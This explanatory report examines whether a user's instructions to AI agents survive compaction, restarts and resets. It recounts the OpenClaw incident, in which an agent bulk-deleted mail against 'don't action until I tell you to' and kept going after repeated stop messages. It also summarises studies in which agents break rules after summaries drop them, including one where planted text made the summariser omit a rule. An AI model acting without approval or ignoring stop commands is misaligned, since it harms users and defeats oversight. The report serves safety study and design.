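# Should a user's override survive an AI agent's restart, reset or context loss?

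## What an override is and where an agent keeps it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing files or running commands, and other software carries them out. It sometimes works for hours with nobody watching. An override is a user's explicit decision that replaces what the agent would otherwise do. For example, the user may forbid an action, change a setting, cancel a job or tell the agent to stop. The default is what the agent or product does when no user decision is on record. An override can disappear from the agent's records or its input while the agent keeps working, and the default then returns.

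### The inbox incident of February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that connects to mail, calendar and messaging accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from some accounts when Yue pointed it at another inbox. She asked what it would archive or delete there, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks.

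The agent began deleting mail in bulk from the real inbox. Simon Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the next few minutes. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the following three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone and ran to the Mac mini. She told the agent afterwards that it had carried on until she "killed all the processes on the host", in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

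Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports "hundreds", and IBTimes UK reports thousands. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent wiped the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. The posts Willison copied give no number.

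Yue attributed the episode to compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a conversation outgrows that limit, the agent's software replaces the older parts with a shorter version. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, repeats this account and her description of the episode as a "rookie mistake".

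The diagnosis is plausible, but it is Yue's own, and she was not sure it was complete. In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and might have missed one. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that the agent, when questioned afterwards, said it remembered the rule and had violated it. If so, the instruction was never lost. But a model's account of its own past conduct is weak evidence, and the agent could have based its answer on what Yue had already told it in the same chat, that it had been deleting mail without her approval. Researchers have since repeated the scenario in the laboratory, as the section on compaction describes.

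Compaction may explain why the agent acted without approval, but it doesn't readily explain why three stop messages, all of them minutes old, had no effect. The more likely cause of that is OpenClaw's code. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the program had aborted a run if the user's entire message, ignoring capitals, was the command /stop or one of six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit, interrupt). None of Yue's messages qualified, and "STOP OPENCLAW" missed by one word. The change added that phrase and "stop don't do anything" to the list. The release notes of OpenClaw (2026) for version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, add "do not do that" as well. The code and the timing are strong evidence that her messages failed because they weren't on the old list, but this is still an inference.

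The program treats a message that doesn't match an entry on the list as ordinary conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, in current versions such a message joins the active run by default the next time the software calls the model. Whether anything stops then depends on the model.

### What the model receives

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The harness, which is the software that runs the model's tools and stores its state, reassembles the model's input for every call. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* lists what counts against the context window on each request: the system prompt, the tool definitions, prompt files, and the full message history with every tool call and its result. So when a user types "never do that again", the sentence changes text or a value that the harness holds, not the model itself,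 and it has effect only as long as the harness keeps and uses that text or value.

What happens to the harness therefore matters. Compaction replaces older conversation with a shorter version while the session continues. A restart ends the harness's process and starts it again, for example after a crash or an update. This erases anything the process held only in working memory, but not what it wrote to disk. A reset deliberately starts the conversation over. In a resume, the harness loads a stored conversation or a saved state and continues from there. A restart without a resume leaves the model with a blank conversation, just as a reset does.

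Products use these terms more loosely. In OpenClaw's command list, *Slash commands*, "/new" archives the session and starts another, "/reset" clears the session in place, and "/reset soft" keeps the transcript and only reruns the startup steps, so anyone judging an agent has to find out what its "reset" erases.

### The places an override can live

The system message is text that the harness puts at the start of every request. The product's developer writes most of it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it loads before everything else and the user never sees it, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*. Compaction doesn't change it, and a restart reloads it. It ships with the product, so an update can replace it. Users seldom write there directly, but harnesses often copy stored user text into it. Cloudflare's agent toolkit, for example, injects its persistent memory into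 the system prompt and keeps it separate from the conversation history.

Most overrides start in the conversation, because that is where the user is typing. Yue's override started there too. It was a standing instruction, which is an override given in words that applies to later actions until the user changes or withdraws it or its scope ends. The user, the model and the tools all add text to the conversation, and the tools usually add the most, so a one-line prohibition sits among thousands of lines of email or source code. Compaction replaces the conversation, and a reset drops it. When Claude Code hands part of a task to a subagent, a second model session with its own context window, the subagent starts without the conversation history. It receives a prohibition given in chat only if the main agent includes it in the assignment.

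A conversation can be saved on disk without being in the model's input. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that the full history stays on disk and that compaction changes only what the model sees on its next turn. An investigator could therefore find a user's exact instruction in the log even though it was missing from the model's input when the model disobeyed it.

Compaction leaves behind a summary written by the compactor, the component that does the shortening, which is usually a language model. The user doesn't write the summary and usually doesn't read it; OpenClaw compacts silently unless the user turns notices on. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and intent, key technical concepts, files with important snippets, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work. That list has no separate heading for prohibitions, so a prohibition has to survive as part of "requests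 and intent", in whatever words the compactor uses. The next compaction can shorten the summary further, and a reset removes it along with the rest of the conversation.

A memory store is a set of files or a database from which the harness loads text into later sessions. Claude Code has two. The user writes CLAUDE.md, and the model writes "auto memory", which holds notes based on the user's corrections. Both load at the start of every conversation, and the project's main CLAUDE.md loads again after compaction. OpenClaw has a similar file, MEMORY.md. After the incident, the agent saved Yue's rule in that file, which compaction would not have changed.

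A rule saved in memory can still fail to reach the model. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of auto memory, whichever comes first, so it doesn't load rules further down the file. Some rule files load into the conversation only when the agent opens a matching source file, and Anthropic warns that compaction then summarises their text away with the rest of the conversation. A model that can edit its own notes can also delete a user's rule while tidying them.

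A settings file differs in kind from all of these, because the harness applies it without consulting the model. The user or an administrator writes it, by hand or through a menu. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md and auto memory as "context, not enforced configuration", whereas the client enforces settings rules whatever the model does. Compaction and resets do not affect the file. The danger is an update, which can treat an override differently from a default. For example, OpenClaw has a setting that controls whether an agent in one messaging service may post to another. After an upgrade, installations that omit the setting take the new default, and those with an explicit value keep it. Two users whose agents behaved identically before the upgrade may therefore see different behaviour after it, because only one had recorded the choice.

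An agent therefore needs to store "off" as a written value. The changelog for OpenClaw's stop-phrase fix also lists a fix of this kind. When a user turned reasoning output off, OpenClaw used to delete the field, which made it look the same as one the user had never set. It now stores "off" explicitly, so the choice survives later changes to the session.

The job list holds scheduled jobs, which are stored tasks that start the agent at set times without a new request from the user. Either the user or the agent, acting for the user, creates them. According to *How automations work*, OpenClaw runs these jobs from the harness's own process and stores them in a database, so they survive a restart. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's in-session tasks belong to the session that created them, and that resuming the session restores those that have not expired.

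A scheduled job may run without the instructions a user gave in chat. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* says that an isolated job starts a new transcript each time it runs. The job may carry over settings the user chose explicitly, such as the model, but it does not inherit the surrounding conversation. Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron*, a guide to the Hermes agent, says that scheduled runs have no memory of the current chat and that each job's prompt must contain everything the agent needs. Saying "Don't email the client this week" in chat will therefore not stop a job that emails the client every morning, unless someone also edits the job. In OpenClaw, stopping an isolated job while it is running cancels that run, but a recurring job keeps its next scheduled time. To end the series, the user has to disable or remove the job.

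A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state that the harness can restore. The harness saves checkpoints automatically, commonly before a risky step. OpenClaw, for example, saves one of the transcript before compacting it, if the transcript is below a size cap. A checkpoint contains every override made before it was saved and none made after, so restoring it can bring back a permission the user has since withdrawn. Resuming an agent can also lose the markers recording that the user pressed stop (see the section on restarts).

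### Lost, reversed or disobeyed

An override is lost when it is no longer in the agent's input or settings, which is what Yue says happened to her instruction. An override is reversed when the harness restores an older copy of the state. For example, if the user switches something off on Tuesday and the harness then restores Monday's checkpoint, it is on again. An override is present but disobeyed when the model has the instruction in its input and acts against it. Researchers use "retention" for whether the override is still in the input after a compaction, reset or restart, and "compliance" for whether the agent follows it.

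These failures look the same to the user. Telling them apart requires the input the model had when it acted, or the settings in force at the time. The difference matters because the fixes have little in common. For example, protecting an instruction from compaction doesn't help if the model read the instruction and went ahead anyway.

Yue's stop messages are hard to classify. The harness may have passed them to the model as text, in which case the model disobeyed them, or held them in a queue until the run ended, in which case the model did not receive them during the run. Either way, OpenClaw already had a mechanism that could have ended the run without the model's cooperation, but her wording did not trigger it.

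The table pairs each storage place with each event, based mainly on how OpenClaw and Claude Code work. Any cell may be different for other products.

| Where the override is | Compaction | Restart | Reset | Resume from an older copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message | Stays | Loads again; an update may change it | Loads again | Usually the current version loads |
| Conversation | Summary replaces the older part | Stays on disk; returns to the input only on resume | Leaves the input | Returns as it stood at the save |
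| Summary | A newer summary may replace it | Same as conversation | Leaves the input | Returns as it stood at the save |
| Memory store | Stays; main files load again | Loads again | Loads again | Stays, unless the copy includes it |
| Settings file | Stays | Stays; an update may change unset values | Stays; session-only settings may go | Stays, unless the copy includes it |
| Job list | Stays | Stays if on disk | Stays in OpenClaw; session-bound tasks do not carry over | Session-bound tasks return unless expired |
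| Checkpoint | The harness may save one first | Stays if on disk | Usually stays | Becomes the current state |

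## Deciding which overrides should last, and for how long

A restart, compaction or update carries no information about what the user wants, so an override should survive all of them by default. The designer should have an override end only if the user has withdrawn it, the task or period it covered is over, or it has reached an expiry date the user knew about.

It is harder to decide how long each override was supposed to last, since users rarely say. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a standing instruction a "side constraint". In its example, a user asks the agent to email Sarah about running late and to show drafts before sending anything "from now on". The task of telling Sarah ends when the email goes out, but the constraint of showing drafts also applies to the next email. The paper's definition of a side constraint covers only a single session, so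 the designer has to decide whether "from now on" still holds in a new one.

A deliberate reset is an awkward case because the user may want to clear some overrides but not others. Someone who starts a new conversation probably wants to drop the old topic, and perhaps the tone and format they had asked for. They are much less likely to want the agent to resume emailing customers after they told it to stop. A reasonable compromise is for a reset to clear preferences about the conversation but keep restrictions on the agent's actions, and for the product to show the user which restrictions remain.

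### The case for keeping an override

The simplest argument for keeping an override after a restart is that the user has already decided. The vendor chose the default for everybody, without knowing this user's circumstances, so the user's explicit choice is better evidence of what they want. That evidence may become less reliable with age, but a crash doesn't weaken it.

Having to repeat a decision also takes effort. Retyping it takes seconds, but noticing that it was lost is harder, because agents often work unattended and a user may learn that a rule is gone only when the agent breaks it. Small chances of loss also add up. If an agent restarts every night and each restart has a 98% chance of preserving a given rule, the chance that the rule is still there after 30 nights is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%. A rule that should hold for years needs a more reliable mechanism than that.

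If a default returns without notice, the vendor's preference replaces the user's, and the user has no chance to object. The result is the same whether a developer clears some settings to fix a bug or to get more people to use a feature. Mozilla's promise to keep users' AI settings in Firefox, covered in the section on restarts, is a response to this worry. If a vendor knows something the user doesn't, such as that an old setting has become insecure, it should tell the user rather than change the setting silently. In an emergency, it can change the setting first and tell the user immediately afterwards.

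### The case for letting an override end

A rule can stay in force after the reason for it no longer holds. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI tool that collects new publications to bring back only peer-reviewed work, which seemed responsible at the time. Then much of the most useful material on AI and education began to appear as preprints and as white papers from AI companies. The instruction stayed near the top of the tool's memory file, and for months the tool filtered that material out.

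The scraper reported no error, because it was working as instructed, and the only symptom was that certain papers didn't arrive. Colleagues kept emailing Illingworth papers that it should have found, and Illingworth took this as a sign of being well connected. The explanation came from reading the memory file. This is one person's account, with no count of the missed papers, but the mechanism is believable and probably common, because users seldom see what an agent leaves out.

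An expiry date would have helped in this case. If the rule had lapsed after six months, the scraper would have delivered some preprints, and the worst outcome would have been a little wasted reading. It would be reckless, though, to let "never email outside the company" expire the same way. The tool could also have shown Illingworth the rule every few months, along with the number of items it had excluded, which would have exposed the problem without assuming that the rule should go or stay. The count matters because a user asked only "Do you still want peer-reviewed work only?" is likely to say yes again, whereas a list of forty excluded reports gives them something to reconsider.

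Another objection to persistence is that some safeguards are meant to turn back on after a user switches them off, because their designers don't want users to disable them permanently. Cars provide a well-documented example.

### A car and an aircraft

Intelligent speed assistance reads road signs or map data and either warns the driver about exceeding the limit or tries to keep the car within it. EU law made it compulsory in new cars by 2024. *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, from the road-safety group ETSC, explains that the driver may switch the system off, but only for the current journey. Under the technical rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), the system must return to normal operation each time the driver switches the car on.

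The law requires a restart to cancel this override, but a manufacturer may make the system's return conditional on the driver's door having been opened. With that condition, the system can stay off when a driver stalls at a junction and restarts. The restart appears to be a stand-in for a new journey, possibly with a new driver, and the regulation allows manufacturers to use a better sign of one. While the system is fully off, a constant light must indicate this to the driver.

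Other settings in the same system last longer. Speed limits depend on the country, so if the driver has to enter it, the European Commission requires the car to keep that choice through a restart. If the car chimes whenever the limit changes, the Commission lets the manufacturer decide whether drivers can turn the chime off permanently. Losing the country setting would make the system less accurate, and silencing a chime harms nobody. The choice to turn off speed warnings expires because driving without them puts other people at risk.

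This is a fair argument for letting some agent safeguards return, but not for restoring a feature that the user merely finds annoying. A company might let an employee turn off the approval step for payments during one task and restore it afterwards. Speed assistance comes back to protect third parties, under a published rule, and the driver knows in advance that it will. Manufacturers must also report to the authorities how long drivers typically leave the system on before switching it off, so regulators can notice a default that drivers reject. A vendor that restores a safeguard could collect the same figure.

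On the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, automation resumed after a human had acted against it, with terrible consequences. The aircraft's flight-control software included MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which was designed to make the controls feel as heavy to the pilot as regulations require. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, meaning a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

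A faulty sensor could keep falsely reporting a high angle of attack. According to FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator's summary of its review, MCAS reset when the pilot released the electric trim switch after using it to correct the aircraft, and issued another nose-down command five seconds later. The cycle repeated each time the pilot trimmed. Each command moved the stabiliser by a further fixed amount regardless of its current position, so several together could exceed what the crew could counter with the elevator alone. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, according to testimony by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. A second 737 MAX crashed the following March.

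The comparison has limits. The reset was one of seven problems on the FAA's list, and reliance on a single sensor was first. A pilot pressing the trim switch was correcting the aircraft and may not have been making any decision about MCAS. Still, the pilot's input was clear evidence that a human was working against the software, and the software used it as the signal to start again.

Boeing's revised MCAS software acts once per high-angle event and can act again only after the aircraft has returned to a low angle. The trim switch can no longer reset it. The pilot's correction therefore holds until the situation that triggered the software has ended, but it doesn't disable MCAS for the rest of the flight. Boeing also capped the total movement so that the crew always keeps enough control, and the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

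All of this applies fairly directly to agents. A user's intervention must never cause the automation to restart, as would happen if recovery logic treated a cancelled job as a failed one and retried it. Elapsed time is a bad reason to resume, and a change in circumstances is a better one. Safety also shouldn't depend on the user repeating a stop command fast enough, which is roughly the position Yue was in.

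### Restrictions and permissions

A rule that restrictions last until the user withdraws them, while permissions expire, would settle many of these cases. The car and aircraft examples both fit it reasonably well. Switching off speed assistance removes a safeguard, so it is in effect a permission, and it ends with the journey. A pilot's trim input restricts what the software should do, and it now holds for as long as the triggering event lasts.

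The reasoning behind the rule is about the cost of mistakes. Suppose an agent has a restriction on record and the designer is unsure whether the user still wants it. Let p be the probability that they do. Let L be the loss if the agent drops a restriction the user still wants, and S the loss if it keeps one the user has stopped wanting. On average, dropping it costs p × L and keeping it costs (1 − p) × S. Keeping it is therefore better as long as

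p > S / (S + L).

If a wrongful mass deletion is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary request for approval, an agent told "don't delete mail without my approval" should keep that restriction as long as there is more than a 1 in 101 chance, or about 1%, that the user still wants it. By the same weighting, the agent should rely on a permission to delete mail only while it is more than 99% likely that the user still agrees. The agent can't stay that confident for long after the task is finished, so permissions of this kind should expire quickly.

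These numbers are invented, but the formula also shows where the rule fails. For Illingworth's scraper, missing an important paper might be five times as bad as skimming a useless one. The threshold would then be 5/6, so the scraper should keep the filter only while there is at least an 83% chance that the user still wants it. The filter should therefore come up for review even though it is a restriction. Asking the user makes sense when the interruption would do less harm than the better guess, keeping or dropping the override, would be expected to do. If a mistake would do little harm, the agent may never need to ask.

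Over-broad restrictions can do more serious harm than this. A user might tell an agent "don't contact anyone while I'm away". A week later the agent finds signs of a break-in to the company's systems, and the restriction stops it from warning the user's colleagues. Restrictions on acting seldom forbid telling the user, so the agent can report the conflict and ask for an exception, but the user may be on a plane and unable to reply. If the agent could grant itself an exception whenever it judged the matter urgent, every restriction would be only as reliable as that judgement, and the user would gain little by setting one. It seems better for the agent to ask about exceptions when the user sets a broad restriction ("Is there anyone I may contact in an emergency?") and to accept that some harm will remain.

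Permissions and restrictions can be hard to tell apart by their wording. "Don't ask me before running commands" sounds like a prohibition, but it lets the agent do more without approval, so it is a permission and should expire like one. Similarly, "You may only use the test server" is mostly a restriction, despite the word "may". A designer who sorts overrides by words such as "don't" and "may" will keep some of the riskiest ones longest. Overrides have to be sorted by whether they let the agent do more or less than before. Some do both, such as "use the new supplier instead of the old one", and it's safest to store these as two entries with separate lifetimes.

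### What published rules require

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should treat instructions, a user's instruction applies, however old it is, until a later message of the same authority contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant, for example by changing the context of the request. When the model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, it should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, but it may consider how much time has passed between messages.

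The presumption applies only to instructions in the model's input. Under the *Model Spec*, a model has to consider the instructions in the document itself and in the conversation it receives. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts remain in the input. A model could therefore follow the *Model Spec* fully and still break a user's rule that the software had cut.

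The document is clearer about who may lift an override. A developer's instructions outrank a user's, so a user cannot count on an override that conflicts with the developer's configuration of the product. The model's own earlier messages and the output of its tools have no authority by default. So an email that the agent reads cannot cancel the user's instruction, and neither can the agent's own earlier remark that the instruction no longer seemed relevant.

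A general OpenAI principle supports the same approach to restrictions and permissions. An agent unsure of the user's goals should err on the side of caution and minimise irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. That favours keeping a doubtful restriction and checking a doubtful permission, at least where the action cannot be undone. The principle sets no time limit on either. These rules come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes a December revision that added principles for users under 18.

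*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Such training can influence what a model does with an instruction it receives, but it can't make a harness deliver that instruction, so neither company's document guarantees that an override will last.

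The nearest thing to a legal requirement is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces in its current form. It applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and an agent that tidies a private inbox is unlikely to be one. The people an organisation assigns to oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

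Article 14 does not specify how long an override lasts, or what has to happen before a stopped system may start again. One could argue that a system which resumes by itself a minute later was never in a safe state. The article also requires that people can oversee the system effectively for as long as it is in use, which is hard to reconcile with overrides that expire without notice. It is sensible to infer from this that overrides should persist, but the text does not explicitly require it.

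No one has to comply with Article 14 yet. Under amendments that the European Union adopted in 2026, it applies from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk because EU product-safety law covers them. A system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. For most agents, then, the designer will still decide how long an override lasts.

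### Six overrides worked through

The table applies these arguments to six things a user might say. The lifetimes are recommendations, and a product with different risks could reasonably choose others. "Lifting" a permission means withdrawing it early.

| Override | Scope | Lifetime | Who may lift it | Ask again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never email outside the company" | All mail the agent sends, including from scheduled jobs and subagents | Until withdrawn | The user, or an administrator with authority over the account | Only when a task needs an outside email, and then for that email alone |
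| "Skip today's report" | One run of one job | Until the end of that date in the user's time zone | The user | No; the job resumes the next day |
| "You may delete these files" | The files on the list, as they were when the user agreed | Until the deletion or the task is finished | The user, at any time | Yes, for any other file or one that has changed since |
| "Stop" | Everything the agent is doing, including queued steps and subagents | Until the user tells it to resume | The user | No; report what is unfinished and wait |
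| "Only peer-reviewed papers" | Literature searches | Until withdrawn, with a review every three months | The user | At each review, showing what the rule excluded |
| "Don't ask me before running commands" | The current task | Until the task ends | The user, or an administrator | Yes, at the start of the next task |

When a user says "Skip today's report", the harness has to convert "today" into a date right then. If it stores the sentence word for word and loads it again tomorrow, "today" will mean a different day, and the agent will skip another report. Reloading the sentence every day would turn a one-day exception into a permanent cancellation. The section on recording overrides describes which other details to store.

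If the agent restarts partway through deleting files the user gave it permission to delete, it can continue after checking that the remaining files haven't changed, provided the harness saved the exact list. If only a summary survives, such as "user approved some deletions", the agent should ask again, because it could easily read the summary as covering files the user never saw. The email rule is a restriction, so if only a vague record of it survives, the agent should follow the broader reading until the user clarifies it.

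"Stop" is the hardest of the six because it can mean abandon this step, abandon the task, or do nothing more until further notice. The agent can't know which the user means, and it should halt before trying to find out. Stopping too much usually causes some delay, which the user can fix with one message. In some cases, such as a half-finished database migration, the agent may need to complete or undo a single step to reach a safe state. A user who stops a running agent may not remember that another job is due at six the next morning, so the harness should also hold scheduled jobs, list them for the user, and let the user decide which ones to restart.

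## How long conversations and compaction lose an override

A user often gives a standing instruction in one sentence near the start of a conversation, which may then grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens (roughly word-sized pieces of text). Compaction can delete that sentence, or the sentence can stay in the input while the model follows it less and less. Researchers have studied deletion more closely, and OpenAI's Codex shows how it can happen.

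### How Codex compacts a conversation

OpenAI publishes the source code of the command-line version of Codex, its coding agent. In *Codex Compression (Compaction)*, sam-saffron-jarvis (2026) traced the compaction procedure through the March 2026 code. A later Chinese-language analysis, *OpenAI Codex 上下文压缩源码剖析*, found new options, but the same summarising prompt and the same limit on the user messages that Codex keeps.

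Codex compacts by default when the conversation reaches 90% of the context window, or 180,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window. A user can lower this threshold but not raise it. Codex checks the token count before it handles a new user message, and again mid-task if the model has more tool calls to make. SyFI TraceLab, which analyses recorded coding sessions, found that 82.5% of Codex's compactions followed a tool result rather than a user message, which means they happened mid-task, when the user may not be watching.

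If the model comes from a company other than OpenAI, Codex adds a prompt to the end of the conversation, and the model that has been doing the work writes the summary. Codex uses the prompt to request a handoff to another model that includes progress and decisions, "important context, constraints, or user preferences", the remaining steps, and any data needed to continue. A prohibition belongs under constraints, but the same line also covers important context and user preferences, and Codex also instructs the model to be concise.

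Codex then discards the old history and builds a new one. It keeps the user's own messages, leaving out earlier summaries, and works backwards from the newest until it has 20,000 tokens. If the last message it reaches doesn't fit, the newer code cuts it short. Codex puts these messages back in their original order and adds the summary at the end, with a note that another model wrote it. The model's replies and all the tool results are gone, except for whatever the summary includes.

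This is fairly good protection for an override typed in chat. Twenty thousand tokens is about 15,000 English words, more than most people type in a session, so "don't touch the payments folder" will usually be kept word for word even if the summary omits it. But a user who pastes in long logs can use up the allowance and push out an older instruction. A rule that the agent read in a file has no such protection, because it arrived as a tool result. If the conversation is too long even to summarise, Codex removes the oldest items until it fits, and the rule from the file may be among them.

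With OpenAI's own models, Codex sends the history to a server, which returns a compacted version. The March code kept the user messages and an encrypted item from that version. OpenAI's current developer guide, whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The new context window can also contain items retained from the old one. A user therefore can't read the encrypted item to check whether a rule survived, and has to judge from what the agent does.

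If a developer has changed the output format or the model's reasoning effort during a conversation, OpenAI's server restates the latest values after an automatic compaction. When the developer triggers the compaction explicitly, the developer has to add the values back. A prohibition written in ordinary words isn't one of these settings, so whether it survives depends on the encrypted item and on which messages the server retains.

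*Codex CLI v0.153.0* (2026), a blog post based on the release notes, describes two relevant changes in the September 2026 release. In an experimental mode, off by default, the model can open a fresh context window with no summary. The system prompt and the project's instruction file carry over, but an override given only in chat does not. The release also fixed a bug in Guardian, the component that reviews Codex's risky actions. Compaction could erase the record of Guardian's earlier decisions, so Guardian might reconsider an action it had already refused.

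### The inbox incident, repeated

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Summer Yue's account of the deleted emails. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete mail, asked it to suggest deletions, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the researchers compacted it with OpenClaw's summarising prompt. They then sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that prompted the agent to carry on but didn't authorise any deletion.

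In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted mail without approval afterward. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had dropped the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it (8%).

This makes Yue's explanation more credible, since compaction with the same prompt lost much the same instruction three times out of four, but it can't show what happened on Yue's own machine. OpenClaw's prompt includes a heading for constraints and preferences and asks for any that the user mentioned, but this evidently isn't enough to make a model fill it in correctly.

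In 47 of the 75 sessions where the rule was lost, the agent still left the mail alone, perhaps because the user had asked only for suggestions. In a session that the paper describes in detail, the summary dropped the rule and also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam email, and the agent then deleted ten messages. A summary can therefore do harm by changing the request as well as by omitting the restriction.

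That may help to explain why restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 but didn't eliminate them. The summaries were the same as before, including any that described the task wrongly. An altered task description is a plausible cause of the remaining violations, although the experiment didn't test it separately.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds, each combined with five continuation messages, so they are not 100 independent trials. The 8% rate is based on two sessions. The difference between 37% and 8% is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from one model and one task.

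### What makes a summary drop an instruction

To find out how general the problem was, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing instructions and tested them in ordinary chat, work with tools, and long research tasks. For each scenario, they inserted every instruction into 50 long conversations, which gave 750 cases for most compactors. In the standard test, each conversation was about 100,000 tokens long, with the instruction in the first user message. On average, the compactors kept 17% of the instructions.

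This average covers very different methods. One compactor keeps only the last five turns, so it loses any instruction from the start of a long chat, and it scored about zero. A method that shortens text by deleting individual words also scored about zero. In tests on conversations of 220,000 tokens, GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the set-up. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular product, but it shows that losing an instruction is common.

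Retention depended heavily on conversation length. In the tool-use scenario, it reached about 90% with conversations of 10,000 tokens and fell as they grew towards 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so a longer conversation left less room for each thing the user had said.

Most compactors also kept an instruction better when it came near the end of the conversation. The researchers attribute this to the instruction's distance from the request to summarise, which comes at the very end. In support of this, halving the conversation to 50,000 tokens improved retention of instructions at the start and in the middle, which were now closer to the request, but not of those already at the end. The tool-use conversations did not show this pattern. Both length and distance work against a rule given at the start of a long session, which is when many standing instructions are given.

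Users can make an instruction a little more likely to survive by changing its wording. In the tool-use conversations, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 24% of plainly worded instructions. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised this to 38%, adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%, and adding both raised it to 37%. Repeating an instruction also helped, but the benefit levelled off at around 30 repetitions, and even a user who did all of this could not rely on the instruction being kept.

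Results also varied by type of instruction. Rules about how the agent should work, such as which steps to take before answering, did worst with every compactor. Preferences between equally good answers tended to do best, but the best result for any type was only 36%.

Inserted instructions might be easier to lose than real ones because they are unrelated to the surrounding conversation. The researchers therefore also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, where software projects record bugs and requests, using sessions in which coding agents had worked on those issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, a much larger share than of the inserted instructions, because some agents had repeated the constraint while they worked.

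### The summariser matters more than the agent

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested rules of the kind a company might give its agents. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent did some harmless work, then received a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Chen tested seven models on nine rules under seven conditions, running each combination three times, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

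No model broke the rule when it was in full view. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The 30% figure is based on 189 of the 1,323 episodes, since the other conditions tested different things. Even when Chen never gave the rule, the agents carried out only 47% of the requests.

Violations depended on whether the rule was in the summary. On five of the models, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary left it out. In some of those episodes, an attacker had planted text to make the summariser omit the rule, so the loss need not be accidental. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 60% of runs with a summary that omitted them, and in none after Chen edited the summary to put them back. Because only the rules changed, this is the clearest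 evidence in any of these studies that losing them causes violations.

Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, with 15 episodes in each cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

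GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in more than half of the episodes when DeepSeek or Claude had written the summaries. Chen concludes that violations follow the summariser and not the agent, which is slightly too strong, because with DeepSeek's summaries the rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. But the summariser did matter more. Averaged across the table, the rate ranged from 9% to 60% across summarisers and from 29% to 55% across agents. Someone who tests only an agent's main model could easily miss the problem if another model does the compacting.

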